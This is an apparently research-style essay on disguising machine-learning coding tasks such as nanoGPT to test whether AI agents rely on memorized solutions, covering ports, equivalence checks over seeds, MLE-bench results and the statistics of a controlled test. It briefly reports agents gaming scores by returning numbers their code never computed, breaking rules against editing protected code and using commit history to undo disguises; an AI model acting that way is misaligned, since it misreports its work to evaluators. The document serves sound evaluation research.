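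A hand-written attention step could be as recognizable as the library call. *MKEvolve* (2026) uses a test problem from minGPT, an earlier Karpathy repository that writes attention out as a fixed series of operations. A rewrite of nanoGPT that follows the usual series may resemble minGPT closely enough for a model to recognize it.

### Porting the script

A port to JAX, Google's library for numerical computing, changes more of the text than any other step. PyTorch models are objects that hold their weights, while JAX models are functions that take the weights as an input. The training step therefore has a different shape:

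```python
def penalty(weights, tokens, targets):
    logp = jax.nn.log_softmax(forward(weights, tokens))
    return -jnp.take_along_axis(logp, targets[..., None], axis=-1).mean()

grads = jax.grad(penalty)(weights, tokens, targets)
```

The rewrite removes nearly all the original wording but leaves the model's sizes, the vocabulary of 65, the optimizer settings, the schedule, the loss formula, the training text and anything left in the surrounding files.

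A careless port also changes behaviour, because the libraries have different defaults. AdamW in Optax, the usual optimizer library for JAX, has a default weight decay of 0.0001, a hundredth of PyTorch's. JAX's GELU function, unlike PyTorch's, uses an approximation by default. These differences may have little effect, but preserving the program's behaviour exactly requires setting these options explicitly.

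### Clues that are part of the task

Suppose an agent receives this script and must lower the model's loss on held-out text within a fixed amount of computing time. Some of the clues are unrelated to that task, while others are part of its definition.

| Clue | How to remove it | Effect on the task |
|---|---|---|
| Names of variables, layers and classes | Renaming | None, if saved weights get matching names |
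| PyTorch calls | Hand-written code or a port | Same results within a tolerance, but a different speed |
| File layout, configuration files, README, commit history | Reorganizing, rewriting or deleting them | None, if the agent still has the instructions it needs |
| Names of the dataset and metric | Neutral labels | None |
| Layer sizes, optimizer settings, schedule | Choosing different values | A different starting model, with a new starting score |
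| The text and its vocabulary | Choosing another text | A different task |
| The loss formula | Choosing another loss | A different meaning for the score |

The task has a time limit, so a replacement that computes the right values can still make the task harder if it runs more slowly. One could also change the layer sizes, but the published scores would no longer apply and someone would have to measure a new starting score.

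The dataset is probably the hardest clue to hide. According to the preparation log in *nano gpt*, a documentation page about running the repository, the text has 1,115,394 characters, of which 1,003,854 are for training. Even with the dataset's name removed, its length and number of distinct characters would identify it if the program printed them. A rewrite could consistently shuffle the numbers that stand for the characters, since the script works whichever number means "e", but the counts would stay the same.

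Some numbers help identify the code but are also part of the task. For its larger models, nanoGPT uses a vocabulary size of 50,304. GPT-2's real vocabulary has 50,257 entries, and in a remark that Willison (2023) quotes, Karpathy reports that rounding it up to a multiple of 64 made training about 25% faster. The 47 extra entries are unused, so a rewrite could use 50,368, the next multiple of 64, and change the task very little. That would remove an unusual number that points directly to nanoGPT.

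### Why equivalence is looser here

The strict definition of equivalence is of little use for training scripts. Unlike an ordinary function, which either returns the right value or doesn't, two correct versions of a training script can produce different weights and slightly different scores.

Randomness is one reason a rewrite that preserves behavior may have to keep the original order of operations. PyTorch fills layers with random starting weights in the order the program creates them, so creating the output layer first gives it random numbers that another layer would have received. On a CPU, the same generator also picks the training passages and the values that dropout sets to zero, so one extra draw changes all the later ones.

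Agarwal, Garg and Singhal (2026), in *How Much of a Real Workload Can LLM-Generated GPU Kernels Actually Reach?*, tested LLM-written GPU kernels, small programs that run on a graphics processor, against the PyTorch originals. They did not reset the random seed before building each model, so the two versions started with different weights and three correct kernels appeared to have errors of 140%.

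Rounding causes differences even when the random numbers match. A computer stores most decimal fractions inexactly, and the order of addition affects the result:

```python
(0.1 + 0.2) + 0.3   # 0.6000000000000001
0.1 + (0.2 + 0.3)   # 0.6
```

A rewrite that is algebraically correct can still change the numerical results. Each training step starts from the weights the previous step produced, so a tiny difference can grow over 5,000 steps.

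PyTorch does not guarantee identical results across versions of the library or types of computer, even with the same seed (*Reproducibility*, 2026). On a GPU, the attention call in the script can use one of four implementations, which add numbers in different orders. By default, the gradients from three of them can vary from run to run, so running the unmodified script twice might produce two slightly different models. PyTorch has a setting that makes calculations repeatable, though usually slower, but it does not make a rewritten script add its numbers in the original order.

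A more practical problem is that the labels on saved weights stop matching when a rewrite renames the model's parts. Inkawhich's remedy in *Saving and Loading Models* (2018) is to rename the labels too. In the example, `h.0.ln_1.weight` has to become something like `stages.0.na.weight`.

*Xe-Forge* (2026), a system for optimizing GPU kernels, first tries to load weights by name and otherwise matches them by position and shape. This would work if a rewrite only changed names in the script. But `ln_1` and `ln_2` have weights of the same shape, so if a rewrite created them in the opposite order, matching by position and shape would swap their weights without reporting an error. The outputs would then differ, making a correct rewrite look wrong.

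### A check over several seeds

A workable definition is that two training programs are equivalent if they give the same distribution of results over random seeds, within a tolerance set in advance. For the example script, the check could have three parts.

1. Load the same weights into both versions, turn off dropout and give both the same passages. Compare the scores, the loss and the gradients.
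2. Compare the learning rate at every step, and the weights after one optimizer step from the same gradients.
3. Train each version from eight different seeds and compare the losses on held-out text, using the same evaluation code for both.

The first two parts find mistakes that the noise between seeds could hide, such as a wrong weight decay. They need a sensible tolerance. *KernelBench* (2025), a benchmark that asks models to replace PyTorch operations with faster kernels, compares the outputs on five random inputs. It accepts a value if

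|output − reference| ≤ *a* + *r* × |reference|

where *a* is an absolute tolerance and *r* a relative one. Both are 0.0001 for ordinary 32-bit numbers and 0.01 for 16-bit ones.

Agarwal and colleagues found that an output of all zeros passes this test on 4 of the 60 problems they examined at 16-bit precision, because the correct values are smaller than the absolute tolerance. One kernel in their own results also passed, even though it normalized the data in chunks instead of whole rows and its rows added up to 384 instead of 1. Gradients in a training script are often tiny, so the same test could accept a version that computes no gradients. Agarwal and colleagues recommend measuring the error relative to the size of the correct output, with a limit of 2% on the total. *MKEvolve* sets a separate limit for each operation by running correct code 20 times and adding three standard deviations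 to the largest error.

The third part needs enough seeds to tell a real difference from noise. *XStack* (Cai, Lu and colleagues, 2026) measured this noise on makemore, a Karpathy repository that trains small language models. The README reports a loss of about 1.92, but eight runs of the unmodified code averaged 1.989, with a standard deviation of 0.017, so the original program would have failed a test that used the README's figure as the standard.

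Suppose the example script has the same spread, and differences below 0.03 don't matter. Let *d* be the difference between the two average losses, *s* the standard deviation and *n* the number of seeds for each version. The range of plausible true differences is

*d* ± *t* × *s* × √(2/*n*)

where *t* depends on the number of seeds. The two versions pass if the whole range lies between −0.03 and 0.03. With eight seeds each and a 90% range, the usual choice for this kind of test, *t* is 1.76 and the range extends 0.015 in each direction. A measured difference of up to 0.015 would therefore pass. With two seeds each, it would extend about 0.05, and no variant could pass, even if the average losses were identical. The spread of the two sets of results also deserves a look, because a rewrite that sometimes fails badly could have a similar average.

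Cai and colleagues used a simpler rule. They ran each rewritten program once and set the makemore loss limit at 2.023, the average plus two standard deviations. If the losses follow a bell curve, a faithful rewrite passes about 98% of the time. A rewrite whose average loss is one standard deviation worse still passes about 84% of the time, so a single pass is fairly weak evidence of equivalence.

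### How well models can do such rewrites

The experiments here tested whether models could produce working rewrites of machine-learning code, but not whether another model could still recognize the rewritten code.

In *SEMREP*, Li, Song and colleagues (2026) trained an open model, QwQ-32B, to write equivalent versions of programs before optimizing them. For GPU kernels, they prompted it for code that behaves exactly the same but differs in style, structure, algorithm or level of abstraction. The trained model then started from its equivalent version to write a faster kernel. On 100 KernelBench tasks it had not trained on, it wrote a correct kernel in at least one of 16 attempts for 93 tasks, compared with 65 for Kevin-32B, an earlier model trained for the same purpose.

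On average, only about 38% of attempts succeeded, so anyone using such a model to make variants would need to discard most of its output. The score also covers the final, faster kernel, so it is indirect evidence about the equivalent version. Li, Song and colleagues, like other teams, checked equivalence only with tests.

They also tested how well their model performed on rewritten inputs, but left out KernelBench because its programs consist mainly of PyTorch calls, "leaving limited room for these perturbations". The example script has the same limitation, since renaming and restructuring leave most of its library calls unchanged.

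Newer models are better at replacing single operations. Agarwal and colleagues found that GPT-5.6 wrote correct kernels for 91.1% of 56 KernelBench problems, compared with 30.4% for the best open model they tested.

Whole repositories are a harder test. In an early trial, Cai and colleagues had GPT-5.5 port 12 small PyTorch repositories to JAX on the same kind of GPU. The ports passed 116 of 117 checks, including whether the same weights gave the same loss and gradients, whether the learning-rate schedule matched and whether the model generated the same text token for token. nanoGPT, one of the 12, passed all ten of its checks, so recent models can do the last step of the worked example.

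Their main experiment also changed the hardware. Seven agents each had to port 20 repositories from GPUs to Google's TPU chips, without knowing which published result the graders would check. Claude Opus 5 succeeded on 15 of the 20, and the seven agents succeeded on 31% of attempts overall. Four of the seven succeeded on nanoGPT. About half the failures were crashes or results that fell short of the target. Opus 5 did better partly because it ran the original experiment to the end and compared its result with the published one before submitting.

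A matching score was often misleading. Two model judges reviewed 102 results that had reached the target and rejected 56. Some broke a rule against rewriting code the agent was supposed to leave alone, but others came from the wrong experiment. One port had been tested on its own training data, and another port's results included the published score beside its own. Two more ports reached the target and passed the judges' review but failed because their weights did not load under the original parameter names. A transformation that changes those names would need a private list that maps them back for the grader.

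*T2J-BENCH* (Feng, Chen and colleagues, 2026) reported weaker results for ports that stayed on GPUs. Its 63 tasks use larger code for fine-tuning and running models, and give partial credit for how closely the port matches the original's numbers and behaviour. The best standard agent scored 0.676 out of 1, and the researchers' own correct port scored 0.980. Their port matched the original almost exactly on single calculations (0.998) but less closely over whole runs (0.961), as one would expect if small differences grow during training. Nearly half of Claude Code's attempts produced weights whose names or structure did not match the original.

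## How well have disguises of machine-learning tasks worked, and how can one be tested?

The closest thing to a direct test of such a disguise is in *MLE-bench* (Chan, Chowdhury and colleagues, October 2024), which turned 75 competitions from the website Kaggle into tasks for AI agents. Kaggle entrants train models on a dataset that the organizers supply, and the best scores earn bronze, silver or gold medals. Many entrants later publish their code and explain their methods, so a language model may well have trained on winning solutions to these tasks.

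### Hiding where a competition came from

The team rewrote all 75 competition descriptions by hand to hide their origin. They removed every mention of Kaggle and the competition's name, and cut any text that an entrant didn't strictly need. The agent was GPT-4o in AIDE, a scaffold built for Kaggle competitions that tries many candidate solutions and keeps improving the promising ones. It attempted each competition ten times using the rewritten description, with up to 24 hours per attempt.

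| Description | Attempts that earned a medal |
|---|---|
| Original | 8.5% ± 0.6 |
| Rewritten | 8.4% ± 1.0 |

The figures after the ± are standard errors. Combining them gives a 95% interval of about −2.2 to 2.4 points for the drop. The disguise had no detectable effect, but the interval does not rule out a loss of up to a quarter of the medals.

The disguise was also fairly light. One competition asked entrants to predict the magnetic interaction between pairs of atoms in a molecule. The rewritten description leaves out the universities that ran it, the deadlines and the prizes, but keeps the column name `scalar_coupling_constant`, file names such as `mulliken_charges.csv` and the same unusual scoring rule. A model trained on text about this competition might recognize it from the column name alone.

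Agents in MLE-bench also start without any code, so the experiment couldn't test a disguise for a starter repository.

GPT-4o was a weak agent by today's standards. Only 55% of its attempts in the main experiment produced a valid submission. It earned medals on 19% of its attempts at the easiest competitions and 3% at those of medium difficulty. A disguise can't lower a medal rate much when the rate is already close to zero. *How Much of a Harness Does a Strong Agent Need* (Brilliantov, Hernández-Cano and Abbé, October 2026) reported a medal rate of 62.5% on 30 of the competitions, using the open model GLM 5.2 in one long session with a few basic tools. An agent this capable could probably do more with a half-remembered idea, because it can turn the idea into working code.

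The unchanged score also doesn't rule out that GPT-4o had useful memory of the competitions. It may have recognized them despite the new wording, as the small model that Zhang and colleagues trained did with paraphrased problems. The shorter descriptions might also be easier to follow, which could hide a small loss. The result is a single average over all 75 competitions, with no separate figure for any that were too recent for GPT-4o to have seen, so we can't use it to estimate how much the rewriting itself affects the score.

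Chan and colleagues also looked for memorization by measuring, for each competition, the average probability that GPT-4o's base model gave to each token of the main page and the five most popular discussion posts. The agent did not tend to score higher on competitions where this probability was higher. That is some evidence against a large effect of memorization, but the most discussed competitions may also have the strongest entries, which would make a high score harder to reach.

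Two other observations suggest that memorization could still have helped the agents. In early experiments, GPT-4's base model, given the first few rows of the dataset from Kaggle's Titanic competition, could produce the next several, so it had certainly memorized some Kaggle material. The agents also earned medals on competitions from 2013 to 2022 but struggled with later ones, though the later competitions were often harder, which could also explain the difference.

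### Comparing an agent's code with published solutions

Researchers can also check the agent's answers for copying. Both teams used Dolos, a tool for detecting plagiarism in programming courses. Dolos converts each program into tokens, ignoring variable and function names, then counts how many runs of 23 consecutive tokens (the default length) two programs share. Chan and colleagues compared each medal-winning submission with up to 50 popular notebooks from the same competition. No submission reached 60% similarity to any notebook, their threshold for a closer look.

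Brilliantov and colleagues ran a larger check in 2026 against 1,350 public solutions to their 30 competitions. Their agent's files were usually much shorter than a Kaggle notebook, so Dolos's usual score, which measures overlap relative to both files together, would stay low even if the agent had copied a passage. They instead measured containment, the share of the smaller file's tokens that also appear in the other file. They compared the public solutions with one another to find out how much overlap is normal, and counted a pair as suspicious if both its containment and its longest matching run were above the 95th percentile for pairs of public solutions.

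None of the 924,750 pairs was suspicious. The 95th percentile of containment was 1.3% for pairs that included the agent's code, compared with 14.3% for pairs of public solutions.

The huge number of pairs is a bit misleading, because most of them compare the agent's solution to one competition with a person's solution to another. A second check covered only pairs from the same competition, 62,207 in all. If it used the same files, only about one pair in 15 in the first check could have revealed a copied solution. The threshold may also be lenient, since people on Kaggle borrow from each other's notebooks. At the 99th percentile, two public solutions shared 45% of the smaller file's tokens. Still, an agent that had reproduced a winning notebook with new names would very likely have stood out.

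Dolos is much weaker against restructured code. Its runs of 23 tokens overlap, so changing one token can break 23 runs, and changing one in every 23 tokens would leave none intact. A model that restyled its code as it wrote would make such changes incidentally. The restructured function with fixed city values that Meeus and colleagues found would probably have passed the check, although it reproduced most of the original's behaviour. An agent can also reuse a winning strategy without any of the winner's code, which Chan and colleagues acknowledge is difficult to detect.

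The second check by Brilliantov and colleagues covers some of this gap. They used a language model to turn chunks of each program into embeddings, lists of numbers that are close together when two texts have similar content. The agent's code was typically slightly more similar to the public solutions than they were to one another, with a median similarity of 0.773 against 0.735. But its closest matches were less similar than theirs, with a 99th percentile of 0.919 against 0.968. Copying would show up among the closest matches, so this is further evidence that the agent didn't copy. The higher median suggests only that its solutions were conventional.

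The agent's use of pseudo-labelling in a competition on grading eye disease is harder to classify. In pseudo-labelling, a model labels the test images with its own predictions and then trains on them too. The agent used it with two different underlying models, while the other systems never used it in their runs on this competition. The researchers call this an independent rediscovery, but they also describe pseudo-labelling as a technique from the Kaggle community. Comparing code can't show whether the models learned it as a general technique or from accounts of its success in this competition.

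Brilliantov and colleagues also argue that a model that had memorized a complete solution could write it out in one reply, without running any code. With the strongest models, single replies did much worse than full agent sessions, which is good evidence against memorization of complete programs. It is weak evidence against memorization of an approach, since an agent that remembers what worked still has to write and debug the code.

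### Newer papers and withheld methods

Other benchmarks rely on publication dates. *ResearchCodeBench*, by Hua, Hua and colleagues, gives a model a machine-learning paper and its code with a key part missing, then runs tests on the code the model writes to fill the gap. Its 212 tasks come from 20 papers from 2024 and 2025. Scores dropped sharply on the 13 papers that came out after the knowledge cutoff of every model in the study.

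Memory of the published code would produce this pattern, but so would several other things. The newer papers might be harder, and seven older papers are too few for their individual differences to average out. A model may also understand an older method better because it has read later papers that explain it, without remembering the original repository. Disguising the older tasks would help test these explanations. If memory of the code caused the gap, scores on the disguised tasks should fall toward those on the newer ones.

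Hua and colleagues also found that larger models benefited more from having the paper in the prompt, and they infer that these models rely on the description instead of memorized patterns. A model could rely on both, so the result shows only that the description helps.

*ResearchGym* (Garikaparthi, Patwardhan and Cohan, 2026) gives an agent the code of five papers from 2025 conferences, with each paper's new method deleted, and asks it to improve on the older methods that remain. The researchers checked by hand that no hint of the new methods was left. To check that the deletions hadn't damaged anything else, they put the methods back and obtained nearly the published scores. The agent could search the web only up to October 2024, and the researchers blocked 160 addresses connected with the papers.

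Using recent papers gives less protection against memorization as newer models come out. The team chose papers for models with GPT-5's training cutoff of September 2024, and drafts of two of them were online by October 2024. The team also tested Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2-Codex, which are newer and may have trained on some of the papers.

In some ResearchGym runs, the researchers told the GPT-5 agent the main idea of the deleted method, which is roughly what a model with a partial memory of the paper would know. On a task about learning new categories of images without forgetting old ones, the agent reached 78.5% accuracy with the hint and 80.4% in the best of three runs without it, while the published method scored 88.0%. On a task about splitting materials-science text into tokens, the agent reached 83% of the published score with the hint, compared with 49% in its best run without it.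 The hint results appear to come from single runs, so luck could explain either one. But even with the hint, the agent scored below the older methods in the repository, and Garikaparthi and colleagues conclude that its main problem was carrying out ideas. If knowing the main idea helps an agent this little, disguising the task can't lower its score much.

*DeltaML-Bench* (Moukpe, Aryal and Kenney, 2026) gives agents a paper, its original repository and its dataset, and asks them to beat the published result. Its 48 tasks come from papers published after January 2024. Hiding the source would be pointless because the agent is given the paper, but a model could benefit from having memorized a later paper that improved on the result. GPT-5's training data, which runs to September 2024, could include follow-ups to the earlier papers in the set. The 18 tasks in *FML-bench* (Zou, Lam and colleagues,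 2026), which build on established methods in public codebases, have a similar weakness.

RE-Bench, from the evaluation group METR, has seven hand-crafted AI research tasks. Garikaparthi and colleagues rate RE-Bench as partly protected against contamination and MLE-bench as unprotected. A hand-crafted task has no published solution of its own, but a well-known technique may still solve it.

Some benchmarks hide the answer but not the task. *ReplicationBench* (Ye, Yuan and colleagues, 2025) tests agents on reproducing astrophysics papers and removes from the text any numbers that would give away the results. This stops an agent from copying a number, but a model that had memorized the paper could still reproduce it from memory.

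### A test for a disguised task

A task builder who uses a famous repository such as nanoGPT can't rely on timing, so they have to test whether the disguise works. The following test combines the methods above with Bisharat and colleagues' controlled comparison.

1. Check that the two versions are equally hard to improve. Run the starter code of both over several seeds and compare the starting scores. Then port a published solution into the disguised version and check that it gains as much there as in the original.
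2. Show the model the disguised repository and ask where it comes from.
3. Run the agent on the original and disguised versions of tasks that have public solutions.
4. Run it on both versions of tasks that appeared after the model's release, using the same rules to disguise them.
5. Grade all the runs by what the submitted code does.
6. Subtract the drop on the new tasks from the drop on the old ones.

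The naming question in step 2 can rule out a bad disguise within minutes. The model should be able to run the code while it answers, because some clues, such as the number of characters in the training text, appear only at run time. Testers should ask the question in separate sessions from the task itself, because an agent may behave differently after considering where its task comes from.

A model can name nanoGPT correctly by guessing, because nanoGPT is the obvious guess for almost any small script that trains a GPT-style model. To measure this, the builder should ask the same question about newly written scripts and count how often the model names nanoGPT. The builder should also ask each question enough times. A model that fails to name the source in 20 attempts could still have a true success rate as high as 14%, since a model with that rate would fail all 20 about 5% of the time.

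If a model can't name the source, that doesn't prove the disguise works, because the model can use a memory that it can't state, as Claude 3.7 did with Lang-43. The agent runs in steps 3 and 4 test for this.

In those runs, both versions need the same instructions, tools and time limit. The disguised repository should have a fresh version history with a single commit, since agents have used the history to undo rewrites. The builder should also block web pages about the original, as Garikaparthi and colleagues did.

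To grade the nanoGPT script by behaviour, the grader loads the trained model and measures its loss on held-out text, using the grader's own code and data. The agent must also have no access to the grader. Moukpe and colleagues audited their runs and flagged 47.9% of those by one configuration of Claude Sonnet 4 for gaming the score, for example by returning a number the code had never computed. They didn't measure how often the audit was wrong, but even a much lower rate of gaming could distort the comparison if gaming were easier in one version than in the other.

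### A worked example

Suppose the agent succeeds at these rates.

| Tasks | Original | Disguised | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| With public solutions | 50% | 35% | 15 points |
| Newer than the model | 30% | 25% | 5 points |

The difference in differences is 10 points, which is the estimate of how much help from memory the disguise removed.

That estimate assumes that the difficulty added by the disguise lowers success by the same number of points on both sets of tasks, which is questionable because they start from different success rates. The disguise removed one-sixth of the successes on the new tasks. If the added difficulty also removed one-sixth of the successes on the old tasks, it would account for about 8 points of the 15-point drop there, and memory would account for only 7. If the two sets are matched for difficulty, it matters less whether the effect is measured in points or proportions.

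The difference in differences also leaves out any memory that survives the disguise, but further runs can look for it. In these runs, the builder tells the agent the original repository's name and leaves the code disguised, much as ResearchGym revealed the idea of a deleted method. If the score rises, the agent had a useful memory that it didn't recall without the name.

Reading the two main results together narrows down the explanation.

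| Model names the disguised source | Difference in differences | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Often | Near zero | The disguise has failed, and any memory still helps |
| Often | Clearly positive | The disguise weakens recall without stopping it |
| Rarely | Clearly positive | The disguise removed help from memory, though some may remain |
| Rarely | Near zero | The model had no useful memory, or it uses one that it can't name |

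The result in the last row is the hardest to interpret, and GPT-4o's unchanged score on Kaggle resembles it. The runs with the original's name are most useful in that case.

An agent that goes straight to a well-known method isn't necessarily remembering the task. Garikaparthi and colleagues read more than 20 runs on the image-category task, and in every one the agent proposed a variation on the same recipe, even though the published method was too recent for it to know. The new tasks also guard against mistaking habit for memory, because the agent's habits affect both sets.

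### How many runs it takes

Agent runs succeed or fail partly by luck, so a builder needs many of them. For two success rates *p*₁ and *p*₂, the usual approximation for the number of runs per version is

*n* = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] / (*p*₁ − *p*₂)²

The 1.96 sets the chance of a false alarm at 5%, and the 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting a real difference of this size, known as 80% power. To tell 30% from 20%, the calculation is

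*n* = 7.84 × (0.21 + 0.16) / 0.01 ≈ 290

So the builder needs about 290 independent runs of each version, or 580 in total. Halving the difference to 5 points roughly quadruples this number. Many studies of research agents are far smaller, and the main ResearchGym experiment had 15 runs.

The difference in differences needs even more runs, because it combines four noisy success rates instead of two. The formula has the same form, with the *p*(1 − *p*) terms for all four rates in the brackets and the difference in differences below the line. For the rates in the worked example, this gives

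*n* = 7.84 × (0.25 + 0.2275 + 0.21 + 0.1875) / 0.01 ≈ 690

That is about 690 runs for each of the four combinations, or roughly 2,750 in all. Brilliantov and colleagues put the price of 24 hours on one A100 GPU at $24 to $85, and GLM 5.2 usage at about $12 per run. With 24-hour runs, the test would therefore cost around $66,000 to $234,000 for hardware and $33,000 for model usage. Shorter tasks would cost much less. Makemore and small nanoGPT models train in minutes on a modern GPU, so a limit of an hour or two might be enough.

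These figures assume that every run is an independent draw, which is only partly true when an agent attempts the same tasks repeatedly. Suppose the true drop varies between tasks with a standard deviation of 20 points. With 20 old tasks and 20 new ones, the difference in differences would have a margin of error of about 12 points, even with unlimited runs of each task. With 100 tasks of each kind, the margin would still be 5.5 points.

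New tasks are slow to make. Moukpe and colleagues started with about 380 candidates and kept 48 after people had tried to get each repository running. ResearchGym uses five papers from an initial 1,387. The tasks may also need replacing when a model with a later training cutoff comes out, since they may no longer be new to it.

The builder can save runs by leaving out tasks on which the agent nearly always fails. In DeltaML-Bench, the best GPT-5 setup with six-hour runs failed all four attempts on 18 of the 48 tasks. If the runs used to choose tasks also count in the results, regression to the mean will produce a drop even when the disguise has no effect.

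A finer measure than success or failure also helps. If the grader records how far each run lowered the loss, the number of runs per version for a simple comparison becomes

*n* = 2 × 7.84 × (σ / δ)²

where σ is the standard deviation of the improvement between runs and δ is the difference the builder wants to detect. If agents typically lower the loss by 0.10 with a standard deviation of 0.05, detecting a fall of 0.02 in that improvement takes about 100 runs per version instead of 290. The drawback is that a few runs with very large gains can dominate the average, and an agent that suddenly recalls a published trick could produce exactly that kind of run. It is therefore worth looking at the whole spread of scores in each version as well as the averages.
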